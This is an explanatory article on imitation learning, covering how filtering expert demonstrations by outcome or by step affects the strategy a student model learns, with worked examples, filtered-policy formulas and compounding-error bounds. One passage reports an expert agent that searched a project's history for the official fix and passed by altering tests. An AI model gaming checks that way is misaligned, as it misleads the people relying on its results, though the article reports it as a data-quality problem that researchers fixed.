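# When filtering an expert's demonstrations destroys the strategy they encoded

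## What does filtering an expert's demonstrations involve?

Imitation learning trains an AI system from examples of a task. An expert, who may be a person or a stronger model, performs the task many times while a program records each attempt. A model, called the student, then learns to predict what the expert did at each point. Some attempts fail and others succeed only after mistakes, so developers usually train the student only on the attempts, or individual steps, that pass a test. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, call imitation of curated or filtered data the predominant way to fine-tune a language model, which means training an already trained model further on chosen examples. Filtering removes errors, but it may also remove part of the method the expert used to complete the task.

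### A bug fix, step by step

For example, users of a web shop might complain that the last page of their search results is missing. A software agent, meaning a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands, has to find out why.

| Step | The agent's action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One failure: 41 items at 10 per page give 4 pages instead of 5 |
| 2 | Open the file that counts pages | The code divides items by page size and rounds down |
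| 3 | Edit the line so that it adds one to the result | File saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | The 41-item test passes, but 40 items now give 5 pages instead of 4 |
| 5 | Undo the edit | The original line is back |
| 6 | Edit the line so that it rounds up | File saved |
| 7 | Run the tests | All pass |

Step 3 is a mistake. Steps 4 and 5 begin the recovery, the actions that bring a task back on course after a mistake.

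The whole table is one trajectory, which is a complete attempt at a task recorded as a sequence of observations and actions. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual format for bug-fixing agents, in which each response also includes written reasoning before the action, and the history at any turn consists of the task description and all earlier responses and observations. At step 6, for instance, the agent might write that adding one broke the 40-item case, so the code should round up only when a remainder exists. That sentence makes sense only to a reader who has seen steps 3 and 4.

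A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. A strategy is a policy's way of doing a task over many steps, in which later actions depend on earlier ones and on what went wrong. The strategy here is roughly to test before editing, test again after every edit, and undo any edit that breaks something before trying another. No single row of the table contains this strategy, because most of it lies in how step 5 depends on steps 3 and 4.

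### What the student learns to predict

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train the student to predict each of the expert's actions from the history before it. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Pomerleau with formalising the method and says that the student's final performance depends entirely on the quality of the dataset. The bug fix supplies seven training examples. In the fifth, the student receives the complaint and the first four actions with their results, and has to predict "undo the edit".

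Training adjusts the student's parameters, written θ, to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_{t} w_{\tau,t} \, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here D is the set of trajectories, τ is one of them, a_t is the expert's action at step t, h_t is the history before it, and π_θ is the student's policy. The weight w is 1 for every step in plain behaviour cloning. The penalty for a step is then about 0.1 if the student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. Lowering the total penalty therefore means making the expert's recorded actions more probable, given the history before each one.

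With a language model, each action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens. Training should not teach the student to invent the computer's output, such as test results. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trains on 30,395 demonstrations of tool use, keeps tool outputs in the history that the student reads but excludes them from the loss. This is called loss masking, and developers can also apply it to the expert's own steps by setting w to 0. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) explains that the student can train on all the steps of a trajectory together, although each turn is in principle a separate example.

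Plain behaviour cloning doesn't mark step 3 as worse than step 6, so the student learns to make the wrong edit after step 2 just as it learns to make the right one after step 5. *From Patches to Trajectories* concludes that a correct final patch is not enough when assembling such data, because the student learns to imitate the steps leading to it too.

### Where the three methods come from

Filtered behaviour cloning is behaviour cloning on only those trajectories or steps that pass a test. It suits offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, and in the offline version the system cannot try actions itself and must learn from a fixed set of recordings, many of them poor. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested whether their new model was in effect imitating the better part of its data. They compared it with percentile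 behaviour cloning ("%BC"), a baseline that ranks recorded episodes by total reward and clones only the top X per cent of timesteps.

Filtering helped in one of Chen and colleagues' tests and hurt in another. On recordings that a simulated hopping robot had produced while still learning, cloning everything scored 27.6 on a scale where 100 is expert level, and cloning the best tenth scored 70.6. On the Atari game Breakout, where they used only 1% of the available data, cloning everything scored 138.9 and cloning the best tenth scored 28.5. Filtering raises the average quality of the demonstrations but leaves fewer of them, and when data is scarce, that loss can outweigh the gain. Chen and colleagues also considered the baseline unrealistic, because finding the best percentage to keep takes trial runs in the environment.

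When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the filter can keep only the successes, and nobody has to choose what percentage of the data to keep. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) did this in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, then trained on the successful trajectories with ordinary behavior cloning. On low-quality recordings of a simulated robot arm, filtering raised the success rate from 46% to 94% for lifting a cube and from 45% to 84% for sorting objects into containers.

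The language-model version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), involves sampling many trajectories from a model and fine-tuning on the successful ones. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem in a training set, threw out those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Removing duplicates this way cut the 7B model's correct solutions from about 53 per problem to about 5. Adding the remaining solutions to the original data raised the accuracy of the small LLaMA-7B model from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%.

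In that work, the model learned from its own successes. The name now also covers learning from successes sampled from a stronger teacher. Most of the software-agent research does this, with the teacher as the expert and a smaller model as the student.

Expert iteration repeats the cycle. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it for the board game Hex. A slow search through possible moves served as the expert, and a fast neural network was the student. After each round of training, the network guided the next search, which made the expert stronger. The system started with no knowledge of good play, and its final player beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. Other versions select the better attempts instead of searching, which makes them repeated RFT.

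### Why developers filter

A model trained on failed attempts can learn the errors in them. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for software agents in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from a stronger model and tested the student models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public code projects. The untrained student solved 7.0% of them. Training on all 10,000 trajectories raised this to 28.5%, and training on only the 5,000 successes raised it to 30.9%. The 2.4-point advantage is modest, and two test runs of the same model could differ by as much as 4.8 points, so the researchers averaged over seven runs.

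There is also a theoretical argument for filtering. Qin and Springenberg show that when success is all or nothing, cloning only the successful demonstrations maximises a lower bound on the student's expected reward. The bound loosens as the student's policy moves away from the policy that produced the data.

Filtering is also attractive because it can be cheap. Programming tasks often come with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right output, so nobody has to pay a human to judge each attempt. In the pipeline that *Marathoner* (2026) describes, the Kimi K3 model attempted 53,000 tasks under each of three agent programs. Of those 159,000 attempts, 40,820 (about one in four) passed every test and were used for training.

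Some tasks have no such check. The teacher in *MindForge* (2026) must rebuild a program from only its executable and documentation, and no clear test score separates success from failure. The developers keep an attempt if the agent declared the work finished and the code builds. For phone-operating agents, the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) uses a second model as judge. The judge splits each request into sub-tasks and requires all of them to be complete. It agreed with human checkers on 94% of a sample of 320.

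Even good tests check only the end of the trajectory. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found their expert searching a project's version history for the official fix, as well as passing attempts that had altered the tests. They blocked access to the later history. Dropping about 500 low-quality successes out of 14,600 then raised their student's score from 40.4% to 41.0%.

### Four filters and what each does to the bug fix

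"Filtering" covers several operations, and they treat the same recording very differently.

| Filter | The bug-fix trajectory | Steps the student reads | Steps the student learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep successful trajectories | Stays | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7, wrong edit included |
| Keep error-free trajectories | Goes | None | None |
| Delete bad steps | Stays, but shorter | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
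| Mask bad steps | Stays whole | 1 to 7 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Keeping only successful trajectories is an outcome filter, a rule that keeps or drops a whole trajectory according to its final result. The tests pass at step 7, so the filter keeps every earlier step too, including the wrong edit and the recovery from it.

Requiring an error-free trajectory is much stricter, because experts make many small mistakes on the way to correct answers. In *VGR-Searcher*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected web-search demonstrations from a teacher model and checked 3,609 that had ended in the right answer for malformed tool calls, empty search queries and similar faults. Dropping every flagged trajectory would have removed up to 40.1% of the correct ones. They instead intercepted faulty calls during collection and had the teacher retry the turn from the same history, up to three times, which left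 faults in 9.8% of the correct trajectories. This saves the demonstrations, but the record omits the intercepted calls and any responses to them, and the finished student works without the interception.

The remaining two are step filters, which keep or drop single steps within a trajectory. Deletion removes the steps from the record entirely. If a developer deletes only step 3, the student sees the expert undo an edit that was never made. If the developer deletes steps 3 to 5, the actions make sense again, but the reasoning at step 6 still mentions a 40-item failure that appears nowhere in the history. For this reason, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) rewrite the reasoning after each cut in *WebClipper*. For comparison, they also had a language model delete the turns it judged redundant, without rewriting the reasoning. Further training on these shortened trajectories lowered a web-search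 agent's accuracy from 71.3% to 60.3% on one benchmark and from 41.0% to 22.0% on another.

Deleting parts of a demonstration does not always make the student trained on it perform worse. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on whole trajectories averaged 48.4%. The average fell to 44.3% when a language model chose freely what to delete, but rose to 50.0% when the only rounds removed were those whose results were not used later.

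Masking leaves the record intact and sets the weight w of a bad step to 0. The student reads the wrong edit and its consequences and learns to undo it, but is not trained to make it. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* uses masking for its phone agents after an outcome filter. When the expert got stuck and repeated an action, the masked repetitions stay in the history to show the stall, and the step that ended it remains a target. Tao and colleagues masked responses that had triggered an error message and gained 2.0 points with a smaller student and 2.2 with a larger one.

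How well masking works depends on how accurately its rule identifies the bad steps. Tao and colleagues sensibly exempt errors from reproducing a bug or running test files, since in the example the agent was looking for a failing test at step 1. But the wrong edit at step 3 triggered no error. The file saved normally and the failure appeared one step later, in an exempt test run, so the edit would stay among the targets. Slinko and colleagues asked a language model to judge each step on its merits, which could in principle catch such an edit, but the model found 28% of the harmful steps among 444 they had labelled by hand.

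### What can disappear unnoticed

Suppose a developer has 1,000 successful bug fixes, and in 300 of them the expert made a wrong edit and backed out of it. A filter that keeps only error-free trajectories leaves 700 correct fixes. The student may well predict these more accurately than the full set, because they contain fewer unexpected steps. But the filter has removed every example of the expert backing out of a wrong edit, and neither the success rate of the data nor the training loss shows this. The problem appears only when the student makes a wrong edit of its own.

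Recovery from mistakes is probably the part of a strategy that a filter can most easily remove without anyone noticing. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes this problem in practice. Its success-filtered data over-represented correct actions taken in correct states, and gave the model much weaker training in recognising that it had gone wrong and finding a way back.

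## What policy do the surviving demonstrations describe?

Filtering by outcome does not have to damage a strategy. When success is all or nothing and the data is unlimited, probability theory gives the exact policy that the successful demonstrations describe, and that policy is never worse than the expert's. Real training departs from these assumptions in several ways, some of them serious.

### Two methods for one bug

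Suppose an expert has two methods for fixing a certain kind of bug. Method A is to edit the suspicious line straight away, and method B is to write a test that reproduces the bug before editing anything. The expert uses A 70% of the time and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, and uses B the other 30% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Share of all attempts | Share of successes |
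|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 420 | 70% | 61% |
| B | 300 | 270 | 30% | 39% |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 100% | 100% |

A student that imitates the successes perfectly will use B about 39% of the time instead of the expert's 30%. If each method works as often for the student as it did for the expert, the success rate rises from 0.69 to about 0.717 (0.609 × 0.6 + 0.391 × 0.9).

That is a small gain, since always using B would succeed 90% of the time. Most of the successes still come from A, the worse method, because the expert tried it more often. Someone who saw only the 690 successes could not tell which method was better, because calculating each method's success rate also requires the failures.

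### The formula

The same calculation applies at every step of a task. Let h be the history so far and a a possible next action. The formula needs three quantities, all of which describe the expert:

- π(a | h) is the probability that the expert takes action a after history h.
- Q(h, a) is the probability that the expert eventually succeeds if it takes action a after h and then carries on as usual.
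- V(h) is the probability that the expert eventually succeeds after h, before anyone knows which action it will take. It is the average of Q over the expert's own choices, Σ π(a | h) Q(h, a).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action among the attempts that succeeded:

$$P(a \mid h, \text{success}) = \frac{P(a \mid h)\,P(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)\,Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

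With unlimited data, a student that minimises the behaviour-cloning loss on the successful trajectories learns exactly these probabilities. We call the resulting policy the "filtered policy". Russo (2026) derives the formula and works out its consequences in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

Filtering multiplies the expert's probability for each action by Q/V, so actions that do better than the expert's average become more common. Because Q cannot exceed 1, filtering can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. If the expert succeeds half the time, the probability can at most double. An action the expert never takes still has probability zero after filtering. The change is tiny when the options are about equally good. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the expert picks between them at random. Filtering raises the success rate from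 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

The formula also explains why an outcome filter leaves most recoverable mistakes in place. In the page-count bug from the previous section, suppose the expert makes the wrong edit in 30% of attempts but recovers and succeeds in 90% of those, compared with a 98% success rate after the right edit. Filtering lowers the wrong edit's share from 30% to about 28%, so the student still sees many wrong edits and many examples of the expert undoing them.

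### Why the filtered policy is at least as good as the expert

Start with a single action. The student chooses the next action after h using the filtered policy, and the expert then takes over. The chance of success is the average of Q under the new probabilities:

$$\sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid h)\,Q(h,a)}{V(h)}\,Q(h,a) = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,Q(h,a)^2}{V(h)} = V(h) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V(h)} \;\ge\; V(h)$$

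The last step holds because the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, and variance is never negative. For the two methods above, the average of Q² is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.495, and dividing by 0.69 gives 0.717 again.

The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, extends this to the whole task. If the student chooses two actions before the expert takes over, the inequality still holds after the first action, whatever history it leads to, so letting the student choose the second cannot lower the chance of success. Two student actions are therefore at least as good as one, three are at least as good as two, and so on until the student does the whole task. Russo uses this argument to show that the relative gain from any history is at least Var(Q)/V², which is about 4% in the example.

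The guarantee covers every history from which the expert has some chance of success, including those that end in a wrong edit. Because the filtered policy depends on the full history, it also preserves how later actions depend on earlier ones. Filtering by outcome therefore does not necessarily break a strategy.

The gain can be much larger than 4% if the expert's later choices also affect the result. Some failures of method A might come from careless later edits, and filtering makes those less common too. In the extreme case, only the expert's choices are random, as when a model writes out a solution and a fixed program checks the answer. Russo notes that the filtered policy then produces the same distribution of trajectories as the kept data. Every kept trajectory succeeds, so an ideal student would always succeed on any problem the expert can ever solve. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics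 model still got most new problems wrong after training on its own checked solutions, so the ideal case leaves out much of what makes the task difficult.

When the task itself involves chance, the student will perform worse than the kept data suggests. Some attempts succeeded because a slow server happened to answer in time. The student can copy the actions in those attempts but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck".

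Russo also proposes a way to check how much filtering has helped without running any new attempts. At each history, the relative gain from changing one action equals the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far the filtered policy has moved from the expert's. A developer who has both models can compute this distance on the successful trajectories. A small distance means that filtering has helped little. It is not yet known how well the check works in large-scale training.

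### Where the guarantee stops

According to *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022), the ideal student for a task with a short list of possible states copies the proportions in which the expert took each action, and chooses at random in any state missing from the data. Filtering makes a finite dataset smaller, so these proportions become less reliable. If the expert makes a backup in 1% of attempts and the filter keeps 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes a backup. The student then has no example to copy, even though the formula gives backups a positive probability.

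Qin and Springenberg ran into this problem with a simulated robot that had to handle several kitchen items in order. The robot scored 62.5 when trained to clone a full set of successful demonstrations, but 28.9 when trained to clone only the top 5%. When they first trained it on a larger set of mostly incomplete attempts and then on the same 5%, it scored 45.6. The robot had learned something from the low-quality data that it could not learn from so few of the best demonstrations.

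The guarantee also assumes that the student sees everything the expert saw. Suppose a project has two configuration files, each live in half of the tasks, and a colleague tells the expert which one is live. The expert always edits the right file, so every attempt succeeds and the filter removes nothing. If the recordings leave out the conversation, the student can only guess, and it succeeds half the time. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees improvement over the expert's behavior averaged over the facts hidden from the student, and that averaged policy can do far worse than the expert.

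*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar loss in methods that pool attempts at different goals and relabel each attempt with a goal it happened to reach. Pooling averages the policies for the different goals, and imitating the successes for one goal then improves on that average. In the paper's two-task example, the improvement is smaller than the loss from averaging, and the final policies earn about 13% less reward than the original ones.

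Showing the student more of the history can restore some missing information, but it may also teach the student to repeat the expert's last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this problem, which can arise when the expert usually repeats its last action and the student can infer that action from past observations.

A student may also be too weak to fit the filtered policy. Russo shows that the student's success rate differs from the filtered policy's by at most √(MΔ/2). Here Δ is the amount by which the student's prediction loss over a whole trajectory exceeds that of a perfect fit. M is the largest ratio between how often the filtered policy, acting by itself, visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the kept data. It equals 1 when the environment is deterministic. With M = 1, an excess loss of 0.02 allows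 a drop of up to 10 percentage points. This is a worst case, but filtering gained less than 3 points in the two-method example, so a slightly imperfect fit could cancel that gain.

The student's weakness also matters because Q measures how well the expert can finish the job, so a filter based on a strong expert's results can favour methods that only a strong expert can carry out. Suppose the student is as good as the expert at method A but succeeds only 40% of the time with method B, perhaps because it writes poor tests. Cloning all the attempts would give the student a 54% success rate, while cloning only the successes would shift it towards B and lower the rate to 52%.

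Finally, the formula doesn't define a policy for histories the expert never reached or never succeeded from, because there are no successful actions to count and V is undefined or zero. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, remove states from which the expert never succeeded, which also means that filtering cannot improve the policy there. The student can easily reach histories that the formula doesn't cover. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp produces observations that appear in no demonstration. Over a long task, such small errors can compound.

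### When attempts have scores instead of passes and fails

Many tasks produce a score, and developers often keep only the attempts above some threshold. This turns the score into a pass or fail, so the formula still applies. The policy described by the surviving attempts is more likely to pass the threshold than the original policy, but its average score can be lower.

Suppose action A always scores 8, while action B scores 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. B averages only 3. If the expert picks each half the time, different ways of selecting the data produce very different students:

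| What the student imitates | How often it chooses A | Its average score |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 50% | 5.5 |
| Attempts scoring above 9 | 0% | 3.0 |
| Attempts scoring above 5 | 77% | 6.8 |
| Attempts kept with probability score ÷ 10 | 73% | 6.6 |
| Attempts scoring exactly 8 | 100% | 8.0 |

The threshold of 9 keeps only the lucky cases of B. The student's chance of scoring above 9 rises from 15% to 30%, as the theorem requires, but its average score falls from 5.5 to 3. When success really is all or nothing and data is unlimited, luck doesn't cause this harm, because a gamble that usually fails also contributes fewer successful demonstrations.

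Keeping attempts in proportion to their scores avoids the problem. Russo shows that this extends the pass/fail guarantee to the average score, and Brun and Sun prove the same kind of guarantee for rewards that arrive throughout a task. A moderate threshold can still do better, as in the third row. Russo found the same pattern with 100 actions, where 99 had widely varying scores that averaged 0.5 and one reliably scored around 0.9. Raising the threshold helped at first because the reliable action passed more often than the rest. Very high thresholds selected the most erratic actions instead, and the student became worse than the policy it had imitated.

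Return-conditioned learning takes a different approach to scores. It trains the student on all the attempts and shows it each attempt's total reward, called the return, as an extra input. At test time, the developer asks for a high return and the student takes the actions that went with such returns in the data. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues compared with percentile behaviour cloning, works this way. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the student's policy is

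$$P(a \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{P(g \mid h, a)}{P(g \mid h)}$$

where g is the requested return. This is the filtered policy again, with "the attempt earned g" in place of "success", so it can select luck in the same way. In the table's example, asking for 10 produces a student that always chooses B, and asking for 8 produces one that always chooses A. The developer has to know in advance which return to request.

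Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the student's average return can fall short of the requested return. If the task has H steps, each step departs from its usual result with probability at most ε, and the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α, the shortfall is at most ε(1/α + 2)H². In a deterministic task ε is zero, so the student gets the return the developer asks for. But even a little randomness matters when the requested return is rare. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and ten steps worth up to 1 point each, the bound allows a shortfall of 1.2 points.

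A shortage of data can remain a problem even when the task is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the better opening move leads to a situation where the demonstrator rarely takes the rewarding action. Only very high returns show which opening is better, and their probability is at most 10^(−H/2), where H is the number of steps. For a 20-step task, that is at most one attempt in ten billion. Keeping the top few per cent of attempts has the same problem. Dynamic programming, the basis of many reinforcement learning methods, doesn't need a complete high-scoring example because it estimates the value of individual steps and can combine good steps from different attempts.

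The effect appeared in a simulation in which a point moves around a plane towards a goal. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, almost every random walk that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained, and the return-conditioned students never learned to earn a positive return. The students did much better when the reward increased smoothly towards the goal, because ordinary attempts then showed which way to go.

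Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, isolate the part of the problem that more data cannot fix. In their gambling game, one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives 1 or −6 with equal probability, and a third is a gamble with larger stakes. A student conditioned on a return of 1 should take the safe action. But the second action also gives 1 half the time, so the student chooses it in a third of its attempts and averages −0.17. More data only makes it reproduce these proportions more precisely. Their remedy, ESPER, groups similar trajectories in a way that ignores the environment's randomness and labels each with its group's average return, so lucky and unlucky outcomes of the same gamble get the same label.

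How much this matters for language-model agents depends on how much luck affects the score. Luck has little effect when the score comes from unit tests that always give the same result, but a large effect when it depends on a changing website or another model's inconsistent judgement. In those cases, a strict cut-off makes the problem worse.

### Fine-tuning as a lower bound on reinforcement learning

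The policy improvement argument compares the student with the expert. Qin and Springenberg instead compare the loss that the student minimises with the goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected reward J(θ). Let p_E(τ) be the probability that the expert produces trajectory τ, p_θ(τ) the probability that the student produces it, and R(τ) its reward, either 1 or 0. The student's expected reward can be written as an average over the expert's attempts, provided each one counts in proportion to how much likelier the student is to produce it:

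$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_E}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_E(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right]$$

For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_E}\big[R(\tau)\log p_\theta(\tau)\big] + C$$

where C does not depend on the student. Failed attempts have R = 0 and drop out, so maximising the right-hand side is the same as behaviour cloning on the successes.

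The lower bound equals the true expected reward when the student matches the expert. Qin and Springenberg use an example with two levers to show how the two diverge as the student moves away from the expert. The left lever succeeds half the time, the right one always succeeds, and the expert pulls each equally often. The successes contain two right pulls for every left pull, so a student trained on them pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and succeeds in 5/6 of its attempts. The best policy never pulls the left lever, and its true expected reward is 1. But the successes include left pulls, and a policy that gives them zero probability has an infinite loss, so the lower bound for the best policy is minus infinity.

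Importance weighting tightens the bound by changing how much each success counts. It introduces a third distribution over trajectories, q, and multiplies each success by q(τ)/p_E(τ). *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes out the bound with its constants:

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_E}\left[\frac{q(\tau)}{p_E(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\,\big(1 + \log p_\theta(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big)\right]$$

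If q equals the student's distribution, the logarithms cancel and the right-hand side becomes exactly J(θ). In practice, Qin and Springenberg set q to a slightly older copy of the student and update it during training, so trajectories that the student has become more likely to produce count for more.

In the lever example, the student favours the right lever by 2 to 1 after ordinary filtering. Using that student as q doubles the weight of right pulls relative to left ones, so the next fit favours the right lever by 4 to 1. Repeating the update gives 8 to 1, and further updates move the student towards the best policy. Each update is much like another round of filtering, because it applies the filtering formula to the student's latest policy, but it reuses the old data instead of collecting new attempts.

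This works because p_E records how often the expert tried each action, including the times it failed. The 690 successful bug fixes lack this information, so A looked more popular but its higher failure rate was hidden. Over a long trajectory, however, the product of the ratios can become enormous, leaving a few demonstrations to dominate training. Qin and Springenberg limit the weights for this reason, which also limits how far the student can move from the expert.

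They tested the method by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model:

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| MATH 500 (mathematics problems) | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.6% | 64.1% |

The AIME gain amounts to three more correct answers on a benchmark of only 30 problems. The experiment is also a weak test of the theory, because Qin and Springenberg did not have the probabilities of the stronger model that wrote the solutions and used the student's own starting point in place of p_E. The weights therefore could not have recovered information about the stronger model's failures, so the improvement probably has some other cause.

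Because the attempts in the robot experiments had scores, the researchers could measure the effect of sampling better attempts more often separately from the effect of importance weighting. In the kitchen task, sampling by quality raised the score from 45.6 to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8, close to the 62.5 from cloning the full set. On mixed-quality recordings of a simulated walking robot, ordinary fine-tuning scored 58.8, quality sampling scored 66.2, and quality sampling with importance weights scored 75.8. On recordings from expert policies, the three methods scored about the same. That fits the formula, since reweighting can change little when an expert nearly always acts the same way.

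Later comparisons have been less favourable. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found that importance weighting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some combinations of model and maths benchmark, and gained little from data filtered by rejection sampling. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that importance weighting trained stably but performed worse than the paper's own method. Both papers were promoting rival techniques, but the mixed results suggest that a tighter bound does not reliably produce a better student.

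Reweighting also leaves the histories in the data unchanged. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that when individual tokens are weighted, the student may give new probabilities to the next token, but the text before it still comes from the demonstration. Similarly, weighting whole trajectories can make a rare recovery count for more, but it cannot add examples of recovery from mistakes the expert never made.

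## How do small mistakes grow over a long task?

The student will eventually make a mistake that the expert never made. In a long task, that mistake changes what the student sees next, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose the student, while working on the page-count bug, opens a file that formats dates. The expert always opened the right file, so no training example has the date file in its history. In this unfamiliar situation, the student edits the date code and breaks a date test. It then starts to repair the test, which has nothing to do with the page-count bug. Each mistake takes the history further from the training data and makes the next mistake more likely.

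The growth of small mistakes over a long task is called compounding error. Its cause is covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the student meets when acting alone. Language-model agents are especially prone to it. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that the model's input at every turn includes the whole conversation so far. A wrong edit therefore stays in the history even after the agent has undone it in the files.

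### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the student chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches. Then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

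One factor of T arises because the student has T chances to leave the expert's path, so the probability that it does so at some point is at most εT. The other arises because nothing is known about how the student behaves off that path. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, which adds at most T.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the student leaves the path in at most half of its attempts, and the extra cost is at most 25 out of a possible 50. At T = 100 the bound reaches 100, which is the cost of failing at every step, so a developer learns nothing from it.

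How close a student comes to the bound depends on when it makes its errors. A student with a 1% chance of slipping at each of 50 steps finishes without a slip 61% of the time. If the first slip ruins that step and every later one, the student loses 10.9 steps on average. To lose 25, it has to slip half the time at the first step and never after that, which is still an average error of 1%. An agent whose only hard decision is where to look for the bug is close to this case. Its average accuracy can look excellent because most of its steps are routine.

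The bound assumes that the student never gets back on course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) that teaches it to do so:

1. Train the student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
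3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of them.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain the student, and repeat from step 2.

If the student tends to open the date file, the second round of data includes the expert's response to having the date file open. After enough rounds, the best of the trained students satisfies

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

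Here ε is the error in situations that the students themselves reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake with 5 extra steps, the main term is 5 × 50 × 0.01 = 2.5 steps instead of 25. If mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

DAgger needs an expert who will answer questions about the student's mistakes. When developers have only recordings, the closest substitute is the expert's recoveries from its own mistakes, and a filter that keeps only error-free trajectories removes them.

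### When the length of the task does not matter

Quadratic growth is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that ordinary behaviour cloning can avoid it without any further help from the expert. With J now standing for expected reward, their bound for an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation is

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{student}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

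where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of different policies the student could represent. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The number of steps does not appear in it. With a million possible policies, a reward of 1 for success and 95% confidence, 1,000 demonstrations limit the student's shortfall to 0.14, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500.

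The proof works with whole trajectories instead of single steps. The student and the expert see the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree anywhere in a trajectory is the same whichever of them is acting. The lost reward is at most this probability times R. Minimising the log loss, which is the behaviour-cloning loss with every weight set to 1, makes the student more likely to reproduce the expert's whole trajectories. It therefore reduces the probability of any disagreement, at a rate that depends on the number of trajectories, not their length. Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct for any given ε.

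The result needs several conditions:

| Condition | Can filtering upset it? |
|---|---|
| The set of policies the student can represent includes the expert's | Yes. The student must now represent the filtered policy, which may be more complicated |
| The data consists of complete trajectories, sampled independently from the expert acting in the real task | Yes, in ways that depend on the filter |
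| The student minimises log loss over every step | Only if the filter deletes or masks steps |
| Total reward stays between 0 and R, and R does not grow with T | No |
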